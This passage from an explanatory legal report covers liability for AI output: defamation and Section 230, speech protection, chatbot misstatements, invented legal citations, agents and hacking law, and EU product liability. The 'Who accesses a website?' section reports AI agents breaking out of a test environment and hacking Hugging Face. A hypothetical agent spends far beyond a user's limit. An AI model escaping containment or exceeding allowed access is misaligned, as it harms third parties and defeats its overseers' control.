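The court was right about that argument, but a plaintiff could make a better one by naming a precaution that the company skipped. Wolf River could ask why Google did not have software compare the overview with the pages it cited, at least when the overview accused a business of fraud. Such a check would miss some errors and block some true statements, and a jury could weigh those drawbacks. Being ahead of the rest of an industry also does not always show reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, although few tugs carried them, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

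Public figures must meet a harder test, called actual malice. They have to prove that the people responsible for the publication knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. General awareness that a model makes errors doesn't meet this standard. The court treated Walters as a public figure, and he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false.

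A company's failure to act on a complaint changes the analysis, at least when its chatbot repeats the falsehood. A newspaper that learns of an error after printing didn't necessarily know of it when it published, but a chatbot composes a new answer for each user. If a company reads a complaint in July and its chatbot repeats the accusation in August, someone at the company arguably knew it was false before the August publication. Adams accepted that Starbuck might be able to prove this. Starbuck would have to show that his letters identified the false statements and reached people who were responsible for the outputs and could have acted but did not. Neither side has given the court the letters, and Adams left open whether a legal department counts as responsible for what the system publishes.

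Notice helps much less when the system invents something new. If Starbuck's letters had said only that he was not at the Capitol, Google could hardly have predicted from them that its system would accuse him of a shooting in October. He could reply that the letters showed the system tended to invent crimes about him, and that Google could have made its chatbots decline questions about his criminal record. A jury might find it reckless to ignore such a tendency. But if every complaint required such a block, people with real convictions could use complaints to hide them. Requiring the company to investigate would be more sensible.

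### The Munich injunction

Under German law, a court can order a company to stop making a statement without finding anyone at fault. A regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), issued such an order against Google on 28 May at the request of two related publishing companies. When someone typed the name of the publishers' online shop, Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI Overview then answered "yes" and linked the publishers to subscription traps and disreputable firms they had no connection with.

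According to *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026), German courts ordinarily treat a search engine as an indirect participant in any wrong on the pages it lists, liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. The Munich court held Google directly responsible because its AI overview had its own wording and structure and contained claims found on none of the linked pages. The court also reasoned that Google could compare an overview with its sources without contacting the page owners. It added that overviews don't need the leniency courts give to search engines, because people can find their way around the internet with links alone. And if Google had to act only on obvious violations, victims of less obvious ones might have nobody to sue, since the accusation didn't appear on the linked sites.

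Google argued that users know they should check AI answers against the links. The Munich court compared the overview to a magazine's front page, which can be unlawful by itself even if the article inside would correct the impression. It also observed that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link. The Georgia court took nearly the opposite view of warnings, though it was considering one well-informed reader, while the Munich court was considering the general public.

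The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process the complaint at that email address and directed them to an online form. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. The Munich court suggested that a duty to check an overview might arise only after notice, but found that Google had not checked even then. A company that investigates complaints promptly might therefore avoid such an order, even under the court's reasoning.

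The order doesn't award damages, and the court refused to ban two of the statements the publishers complained about. Google told reporters that the decision was not final and that it would appeal, according to Security Management. There appears to be no appeal ruling yet.

Other German courts may not follow Munich. Vetrugno sees convergence in rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, but a Berlin regional court took a different view on 1 June 2026, in a case about trade marks and unfair competition. According to the law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the Berlin court thought that users understand AI summaries as drawn from other people's websites, and declined to treat them as the search engine's own commercial statements. The Hamm court has allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which may settle the question.

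### Who provided the information under Section 230?

Section 230(c)(1) prevents courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider". Section 230(f)(3) defines such a provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. An AI company can therefore lose the protection if it is even partly responsible for creating a statement.

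Almost any website helps develop its users' posts, if only by formatting them, so courts had to limit what counts as development. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court asked whether the site had materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. The site matched people looking for housemates and required them to pick their sex and other protected characteristics from menus. It lost its immunity for those answers but kept it for whatever users wrote in an open comment box. The court added that a site may correct the spelling in a user's message, but is responsible if it deletes the "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal a painting.

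Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a local cardiologist, and it quotes a false claim on a patient's blog that she lost her licence. The company has a good claim to immunity because the blogger supplied the accusation. If the chatbot faithfully summarises the blog in its own words, the company would probably keep its immunity, because the accusation still came from the blogger. If the blogger wrote that the medical board had cleared her and the summary left that out, the system created the accusation, much like the website that deleted the "not". If the accusation appeared on no web page, it is hard to see who other than the company could have provided it.

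Baughman (2026) argues in *Defamation by chatbot* that the defense that a model only remixes other people's text should fail if the false claim existed nowhere before the chatbot produced it. She represents Starbuck against Google, so she has an interest in the question, but her reading fits the statute well. She also cites the law professor Eugene Volokh's observation that people speak by rearranging words they have encountered and are still liable for libel.

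A company could also argue that the chatbot itself is the other provider, since its developer can't predict each answer. *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (Brown, 2026) raises this possibility and gives Volokh's objection that immunity would leave the victim with nobody to sue. Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, told The Washington Post in 2023 that it "will not be a defense" when ChatGPT creates unlawful content. His opinion, given 27 years after the law passed, doesn't bind any court.

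A company has a stronger case for immunity when the user supplies the harmful part. Someone who tricks a chatbot into accusing a named doctor of murder is at least partly the author of the accusation. Jess Miers, a law professor at the University of Akron, told Brown that developers control their chatbots too closely to qualify under Section 230. But she finds it hard to justify liability when a company took reasonable precautions and the user deliberately got around them, and she expects that generative AI will eventually need its own kind of immunity. Brown also warns that excluding all generative AI from Section 230 could lead smaller companies to withdraw useful tools. These are sensible reasons for a new rule, but the current statute does not protect a company that was partly responsible for the content, even if it was careful.

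### Recommendation algorithms and AI-written advertisements

Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) describes how courts already disagree about software that selects other people's content. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit allowed claims over a video feed that had allegedly directed harmful content to a child, because a personalised feed may count as the platform's own product. In *Patterson v. Meta* (2025), a New York appeals court held that recommending posts is an editorial function that Section 230 protects. The court warned that platforms would face practically unlimited liability for what others post without that protection.

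The disagreement between *Anderson* and *Patterson* hardly affects cases where an AI system invents an accusation, because neither decision protects a company's own content. It matters more for AI search. Under the reasoning in *Anderson*, a company might be responsible for choosing a false article and placing it at the top of an answer, even if it quoted the article exactly, while *Patterson* would probably protect that choice.

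In *Bouck v. Meta*, scammers allegedly used Meta's generative tools to write advertisements for a fraudulent investment scheme. In March 2026 a federal trial court in California held that Section 230 did not bar the claims at the motion-to-dismiss stage. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter recount an example from the opinion in which the scammers ask for an advertisement promising astronomical weekly returns and the tool writes a pitch about no longer living from paycheck to paycheck. The court would regard that language as Meta's.

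Baran and her co-authors, all lawyers, call this conclusion unprecedented and say the court could have held only that Meta had contributed materially to the advertisements. The difference may matter because someone who assists a fraud is usually liable only if they knew about it, while some laws make the creator of a false advertisement liable without proof of knowledge.

The court's example is open to criticism because the fraudulent part, the promise of astronomical returns, came from the scammers. Another judge might regard the tool's sentences as incidental to the fraud. The plaintiffs would have a stronger case if the tool had added a false claim of its own, such as a record of past profits.

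### Why many chatbot cases never reach Section 230

Quinn Emanuel attributes Section 230's small role in chatbot cases so far to the claims plaintiffs choose. Many sue over the system's design rather than the publication of someone else's words. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed parents to sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and had allegedly encouraged their sons to drive dangerously fast. Their claim did not depend on any message a user had posted. Megan Garcia's complaint about missing age checks on Character.AI is similar. Even her complaints about what the characters said concerned text the company's model had generated.

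Defendants don't always raise Section 230 either. Google left it out of its motion in Starbuck's case and assumed, for that motion only, that AI output can be defamatory. This was probably tactical, because a company with other good defences gains little by risking an unfavourable ruling that later plaintiffs would cite. OpenAI beat Walters on ordinary defamation law, and the decision leaves the scope of Section 230 unsettled.

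### Is the output protected speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to punish speech, and it applies even when a court orders one private party to pay another for speech. Defamation law already reflects this through the actual malice rule, but the First Amendment could matter more in suits over physical injury. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court held that the First Amendment barred parents from suing over a song they blamed for their son's suicide. If chatbot output had the same protection, families would have to base their claims mostly on defects in the app around the model.

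In May 2025, Judge Conway rejected Character Technologies' free speech argument in Garcia's case, "at least for now", as The Star's *US judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights* reported. She was not prepared to hold, at the pleading stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared its characters to other expressive media, but in her view it had not explained why words that a language model strings together are speech. She left open whether they can be, and the case settled before she decided the question.

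A company that calls the output its own expression weakens its other defences. Miers describes chatbots as "tightly controlled, expressive systems" that reflect their developers' intentions. This description supports a First Amendment defence, but it is also her reason for arguing that chatbots should not get Section 230 immunity. It is also hard to reconcile with the usual defence on fault, that nobody at the company chose the sentence or knew of it. The speech argument is more convincing for a general policy, such as an instruction to discuss politics neutrally, than for an accusation the system generated by accident.

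An argument based on the users' right to receive information avoids this difficulty, and Conway allowed Character Technologies to assert its users' rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back foreign communist propaganda unless the addressee asked for it. The Court relied on the rights of the American recipients, not those of the foreign senders. People who ask a chatbot about religion or politics are likewise looking for ideas. If chatbots' answers had no protection, a state could forbid them to criticise the governor.

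One reply is that people had written the propaganda in *Lamont*, so the case doesn't establish a right to receive text that nobody wrote. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a related doubt in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) when she asked whether any human being has made an expressive choice if a platform leaves it to an AI system to decide which posts are hateful. The example of the governor suggests that courts should still give chatbot output some protection, because a ban would restrict what citizens can learn regardless of who or what composed the answer.

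But users' rights would not defeat every claim. People have little interest in receiving a false accusation about a solar installer, and the First Amendment already permits liability for defamation when the plaintiff proves the required fault. A lawsuit over a missing age check also restricts adults' access to ideas much less than a lawsuit claiming that a chatbot should never have discussed suicide.

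The Munich court accepted that Google can in principle rely on Germany's constitutional protection of opinion. It gave that protection little weight because the overview was produced by an algorithm, did not express any person's conviction and mainly served Google's business. It held that the protection was weaker still because the opinion rested on false facts.

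## Who is responsible when a business, a professional or an AI agent acts on the output?

The business or professional who used the system is usually the first to be held responsible. Courts have so far applied existing duties, such as an airline's duty to give passengers accurate information and a lawyer's duty to give the court honest citations, even when a chatbot produced the text. Cases involving AI agents, which click, buy or send messages for a user, are harder because sometimes no person chose the act that caused the harm.

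### The airline that blamed its chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

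The dispute went to a small claims tribunal in British Columbia. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treated it as a case of negligent misrepresentation, a form of negligence that covers careless false statements and can compensate purely financial loss. Moffatt had to prove that:

- Air Canada owed them a duty of care
- its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading
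- it made the statement negligently
- Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement
- this reliance caused a loss

The duty followed from the relationship between a company and its customer. On reliance, the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a website was accurate and another was not.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean, in his words, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". The airline may not have meant that, but its argument would have been weak even if a human had given the advice, since companies are generally responsible for what their employees tell customers at work. Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website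 and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

The decision is well known but has limited authority. Business Law Today points out that it did not come from a court, and Air Canada defended itself badly. The airline said nothing about how the chatbot worked and relied on contract terms without supplying a copy. A company that supplied its terms and displayed a clear warning could argue more persuasively that the customer should not have relied on the answer. Even so, a passenger who asks an airline about its own fares has more reason to trust the reply than the journalist who asked ChatGPT about Mark Walters.

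The business that deploys a chatbot is also the natural defendant for practical reasons. The customer knows who the business is, and the business can check answers against its own policies, which the developer of a general-purpose model has probably never seen. Moffatt lost only money, so a negligence claim against a developer would also have been difficult, because companies owe strangers only a narrow duty for purely financial loss. Whether the business can recover the money from the developer depends mostly on their contract.

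### Lawyers who file invented citations

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers cited at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the judge questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also invented. According to Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*, now the standard count of such incidents, the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, more for failing to check the citations and then defending them than for the original error.

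Damien Charlotin, who tracks AI hallucinations in legal filings, had found 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*), up from about 712 the previous December (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*). But new cases are being added more slowly. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He largely credits better models and tools for the slowdown, and told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered.

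These figures cover people representing themselves as well as lawyers. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, found in 2025 that people without lawyers accounted for most of the American cases. The database leaves out errors that nobody noticed. An opponent can quickly discover that a case doesn't exist, but may miss a false account of a real one.

Some recent penalties have been much heavier than the one in *Mata*. A federal judge in New York imposed sanctions that ended a case, then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered the false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The European Court of Human Rights barred a lawyer whose submissions cited nonexistent cases and made-up paragraphs of real judgments, according to The Irish Times' *Lawyer barred from European court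 over ‘numerous’ errors in submissions* (2026). New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer in a murder appeal after ChatGPT invented police testimony, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

Judges can be lenient towards a lawyer who had little chance to check a brief. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for it anyway.

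A fine paid to the court does not compensate the client, who would normally have to sue the lawyer for malpractice. The lawyer could try to recover that loss from the chatbot's developer, but the developer would have a good argument that checking citations was the lawyer's job.

### Doctors who follow or reject AI advice

A lawyer can look up a citation in a minute, but a doctor often can't tell whether an AI system's advice is right until after treating the patient, so a jury has to judge the doctor's decision to trust it.

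In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested how jurors might do this. In March 2020 they recruited a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults, of whom 1,356 passed the comprehension checks. Each participant read one version of a story in which a hospital's AI system recommends a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. The system recommends either the standard dose or one five times as large, the doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms her. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. A lower rating suggests a higher risk of liability.

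Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 American adults. They also surveyed 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors, since German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom they appoint themselves. The average ratings were:

| AI advice and doctor's response | Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
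|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | Unusual | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | Unusual | 5.09 | 5.16 | about 6.1 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |

The 2020 results suggest that jurors may blame a doctor who receives unusual advice from an AI system more than a colleague whose system recommended the usual treatment, whether she accepts the advice or rejects it. A doctor who gave the same drug at the standard dose scored 5.77 if the system had recommended that dose, but only 4.55 if she had overruled the system to give it. The gap is about three quarters of the typical spread in people's answers (Cohen's d = 0.76, where 0.5 counts as a medium effect and 0.8 as a large one). Accepting the unusual advice scored slightly higher than rejecting it (d = 0.31), but lower than following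 standard advice (d = 0.43).

Tobia and colleagues concluded, more optimistically, that tort law might encourage doctors to use AI, because jurors did not punish them for accepting its advice. That conclusion is reasonable but incomplete, because jurors gave by far the largest penalty to doctors who overruled a standard recommendation (d = 1.14), which a good doctor sometimes should do.

The bind was weaker in the American replication. The penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points to 0.71 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.97). A doctor who gave the standard dose lost 0.42 points if the AI system had disagreed, and there was no longer a detectable difference between accepting and rejecting unusual advice. Among the German doctors, unusual advice carried no detectable penalty whether the fictional doctor accepted or rejected it, though a small penalty could easily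 go undetected in a sample of 248.

These participants read a short scenario alone, while real jurors would hear rival experts and argue with each other. The participants also knew that the treatment had gone wrong, so in every version where the doctor rejected the advice, the software looked right in hindsight. Nearly all the averages were above the midpoint of 4, so the experiments are better evidence about which choice is riskier than about how often doctors would lose.

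The patient might also sue the developer. American courts usually let the maker of a prescription drug or medical device meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. A developer of medical AI could argue for the same rule, but the rule would not protect the developer if the system's design was defective.

### Why software is not an agent in law

In law, an agent is a person or company that agrees to act for somebody else, called the principal, under the principal's control. Contracts that an agent makes within its authority bind the principal. If the agent is an employee who carelessly injures someone while doing their job, the employer must usually pay even if the employer did nothing wrong, and the victim can also sue the employee.

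An AI agent cannot agree to anything, owe anyone loyalty or pay damages, so courts treat it as a tool. This makes some claims harder to win. Someone hit by a delivery driver only has to prove that the driver was careless to hold the employer liable. When software makes the mistake, there is no careless employee, so the plaintiff has to prove the company's own negligence or a defective product. A court could extend the rule for employers to software by analogy. The *Moffatt* tribunal came close when it said that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, but it also found that the airline had been careless.

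### Who "accesses" a website?

Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the ruling in Amazon's case against Perplexity as the first by a federal appeals court on AI agents and hacking law. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop on Amazon for the user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site and sued in November 2025 when Perplexity did not comply. Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation.

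Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains a precedent that favored Amazon. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a website may shut out another company even if users have shared their passwords with that company. In March 2026 a trial judge agreed with Amazon and issued a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues.

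The Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction on 4 August. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site, according to the opinion as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person" and held that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) reports that the court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminals.

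The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the hacking claims, and they sent the case back to the trial court. They expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the assistant does. Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, notes that a company that does more to steer its users' agents might, at some undefined point, become the one accessing the site. He also asks where the ruling leaves users. The court said that Amazon could still regulate their access through its terms of service, so a shopper who sends an agent to a site that bans agents may be breaking a contract.

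The court's answer is less useful when no customer gave the agent its task. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed similar incidents. Some of Anthropic's models had been told that everything around them was simulated. Techdirt reports a general view that neither company broke the hacking law, partly because the law requires intentional access and no human decided to break in. If an agent damages a company's systems, the company could still argue that the developer tested the agent carelessly, because negligence doesn't require intent.

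### Two states' answers to autonomy

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It creates no new liability, so the plaintiff must still prove negligence, a defect or some other wrong.

AB 316 also allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, which may let defendants make part of the barred argument in another form. A developer can't argue in its defense that its agent acted on its own, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. This will be more convincing for a bizarre failure than for one that testers have seen before.

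Delaware may instead create a new type of company that people could sue. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, July 2026) describes an "artificial intelligence company" that an AI agent would manage from day to day. The company could own property and be sued in its own name. Its single owner would be liable for its debts only after failing to give it enough capital or using it for fraud or a wilful violation of law. The scheme would run for 30 months under state supervision. Legislators have not passed it and will probably not consider it before 2027.

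The Delaware House of Representatives' draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), addresses the problem of proving a machine's state of mind by presuming that the agent knows whatever it can derive from its training and intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its acts. That would make some claims easier to prove, though a victim might collect only what the company holds. The draft limits this danger by allowing tests only with other businesses that have been warned first, but a bystander could still be hurt. Another reason for caution, reported in The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*, is that Patibanda-Sanchez is the state official who would run the scheme and Nay founded the firm building it.

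### An agent books the wrong trip

Suppose Maria, who lives in California, asks the AI agent on a travel company's website to book a family holiday for no more than $2,000. She mentions that her son has a severe peanut allergy. The agent, which runs on another company's model, spends $9,000 on a non-refundable package. The package includes a food tour whose listing says it cannot cater for nut allergies. Maria's son eats something on the tour and is hospitalized.

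**The user.** The hotel and airline will want to keep Maria's money. State laws on electronic transactions generally allow software to form a contract even if no human reviewed the terms. Maria would argue that the agent exceeded her limit. If the agent were human, that argument would succeed only if the sellers had no good reason to think the agent had authority, and here they saw a valid card and an ordinary booking. She will probably have to pay them and try to recover the money elsewhere.

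Maria's best claim is against the travel company, which deployed the agent. She can argue that it broke its contract by ignoring her instructions and was careless to let the agent spend her money without a check. A few lines of code could have compared the price with her limit or asked her to confirm the purchase. Under AB 316 the company cannot blame the agent's autonomy, and overspending is too obvious a risk to call unforeseeable. Its better arguments are that its terms of use limit what she can recover, and that she should have read the confirmation and the tour's warning. A jury might put part of the blame for her son's injury on her or on the tour operator.

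**The developer.** Maria has no contract with the company that trained the model, and a negligence claim for the lost $9,000 would probably fail because the loss is purely financial. Her son's injury is physical, so the developer may have owed him a duty of care, and he could also argue that the model was a defective product. He would need to show, for instance, that the model often stopped following safety instructions during long tasks and that the developer knew or should have known this. The developer would reply that the travel company wrote the agent's instructions, gave it access to payment cards and decided not to ask for confirmation. This reply would be strong if the developer had warned its business customers about the failure. If Maria had used the developer's own booking agent instead, the developer would have made those choices itself and would also face the claims against the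 deployer.

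## What have legislators done about liability for AI harm?

European Union legislation treats an AI system as a product, while American courts still disagree about whether it is one. Under the EU rule, the maker is liable for a defect without proof of carelessness. The rule covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Congress appears to have passed nothing comparable. American states have mostly adopted narrow laws on chatbots, and only some of those laws let an injured person sue.

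### What the European directive covers

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a product liability directive from 1985. Each of the EU's 27 member states passes its own law to achieve what the directive requires, and generally may not give victims more or less protection than the directive does. The old rules continue to govern products already on the market.

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) includes software in its definition of a product. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, add that this applies whether the software is stored on a device or runs in the cloud as a service. OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as "a software-based service" would therefore not help it avoid strict liability in Europe, though it might in California.

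The same recital gives chatbot companies another argument, because it excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that advised readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A chatbot company could compare its answers to that column, though the comparison is fairly weak, since the newspaper only carried the advice while the software composes it, and the recitals expressly treat AI providers as manufacturers. Still, EU courts could face the same difficulty as American courts in separating design from content.

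A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has somebody else make it, or puts their own name on it. A travel company that sells another firm's AI agent under its own brand is therefore responsible for the agent's defects. The company that trained the model can also be liable, as the maker of a defective component, and the victim may claim the full amount from either. The model's developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the travel company's design or instructions. A business that substantially modifies somebody else's product and supplies it also becomes a manufacturer. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, expects this rule to apply to anyone who copies an open-source project, rebuilds it and sells the result.

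Victims can recover for death, bodily injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of private data. They can also recover for medically recognised harm to psychological health, which the recitals limit to certified conditions that affect a person's general health and could require treatment. A diagnosed psychosis would probably qualify, but a few nights of poor sleep would not. American negligence law usually allows less recovery for purely emotional injury.

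The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, privacy breaches or discrimination. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for injuries but not for lost money. If Maria and her son lived in Europe, he could claim under the directive for his allergic reaction, but she could not claim for the $9,000 her agent overspent. Wolf River Electric could not claim either, because only human beings can.

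### Defects, updates and defences

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, including foreseeable misuse by children. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and terms of use cannot limit the company's liability to the injured person. A defendant in OpenAI's position could still argue that the user's fault should reduce or remove its liability.

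Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. This largely avoids Ramakrishnan's objection that a bad tendency that emerged in training isn't recognisably a design choice. A European claimant has to show that the chatbot was less safe than people are entitled to expect, but does not have to identify the design choice that made it less safe.

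Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably appeared after they released the product. The directive removes that defence when the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. Control lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, so a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers practically never loses it. Releasing a better version doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective. An update that amounts to a substantial modification counts as putting the product on the market again, which could bring a chatbot from 2025 under the new rules.

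The state-of-the-art defence protects a company that proves nobody could have discovered the defect. Courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the company's engineers knew. A developer might succeed with this defence after a new kind of failure. It would struggle to use the defence when a model invents facts or flatters users, even if nobody can trace a particular answer to particular weights, because researchers have documented both problems for years.

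Open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. They lose the exemption if they charge a price or collect personal data for most purposes other than improving the software's security or compatibility. When a company builds a volunteer's free software into a commercial product, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for defects in that software. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a large company that publishes model weights at no charge. The release may serve its business, and the recitals describe open-source licences as allowing anyone to run, change and redistribute the software, which some model licences restrict.

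### A claim by an injured user

Suppose the company launched the health chatbot in January 2027, and the woman who suffered internal bleeding after it approved ibuprofen with her warfarin lives in Hamburg. She must prove her injury, the defect and the causal link between them. No presumption covers the injury, but hospital records will prove it.

She would probably first ask the court to order the company to disclose its evidence. To get the order, she needs enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, and the chat log and her medical records should be sufficient. She could ask for the company's tests on drug interactions and for similar complaints from other users. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate and must consider trade secrets, but it can require the company to present technical evidence in a form she can understand.

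The directive then offers her several presumptions:

| What she establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | The chatbot was defective |
| The chatbot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The chatbot was defective |
| An obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the harm | The chatbot was defective |
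| The chatbot was defective, and such a defect typically causes this kind of harm | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The element that she has shown to be likely |

Suppose the company complies, and its tests show that the chatbot missed 4 per cent of well-known dangerous drug combinations. She would argue that the public is entitled to expect better from a product sold for health advice. She could also call the answer an obvious malfunction, but the recitals' example of one is an exploding glass bottle, and a fluent mistake by a usually accurate system is less obvious. If the court accepts that the chatbot was defective, causation should be fairly easy to prove, because the combination is known to cause bleeding.

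If the test results are inconclusive, she can argue that the technology makes proof excessively difficult. She doesn't have to explain how the model works or how that makes causation harder to prove. She still has to show that a defect is likely. The directive doesn't define "likely", and national courts may interpret it differently.

The company may rebut any of these presumptions. For example, a message showing that she took the ibuprofen before asking about it would break the causal link. Evidence that her pharmacist had warned her could reduce her damages. If she wins, the company must cover her medical costs and lost earnings, but compensation for pain depends on German law.

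A family suing over a suicide would get less help. The presumption of causation applies only if the defect typically causes that kind of harm, and the company would dispute that a flattering chatbot typically leads to suicide. The family might have to rely on the last row of the table. Victims of a violent user would have one advantage, because once they establish the defect and the causal link, the user's act doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability.

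### Which states have transposed it

Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had passed national laws by about September 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and the law appeared in the federal gazette on 27 October, Januschewsky reports. Austria had only a ministry draft as of 4 December. Reed Smith counted eleven other countries with drafts, including Italy, the Netherlands and Poland. France had published no text, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Some of these countries may have acted since.

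If a country is late in passing the national law that implements a directive, claimants can be left worse off, because a directive does not by itself give one private party rights against another. If Spain misses the deadline, a user injured there could not sue a chatbot company on the directive's text alone. Spanish judges would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they could, and the user might have a claim against the state for its delay.

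Even the states that act on time may adopt different rules. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), who write for defence lawyers, object that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the difficulty test in their proposals. Claimants might then choose to sue where courts grant presumptions most readily. The directive doesn't expressly allow this variation, so the Court of Justice may have to rule on it. The directive does allow states to limit the state-of-the-art defence, and Finland will continue to exclude it.

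### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The product liability directive does not help companies, or people who suffer only discrimination or financial loss. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 for claims that depend on fault, would have helped some of them. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The claimant would still have had to prove the fault and show that the output caused the damage.

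Suppose a bank uses an AI system to screen loan applications and fails to monitor it as the law requires. A rejected applicant who proves this failure would normally also have to show that proper monitoring would have changed the result. Under the withdrawn directive, a court could have presumed that link if it was reasonably likely.

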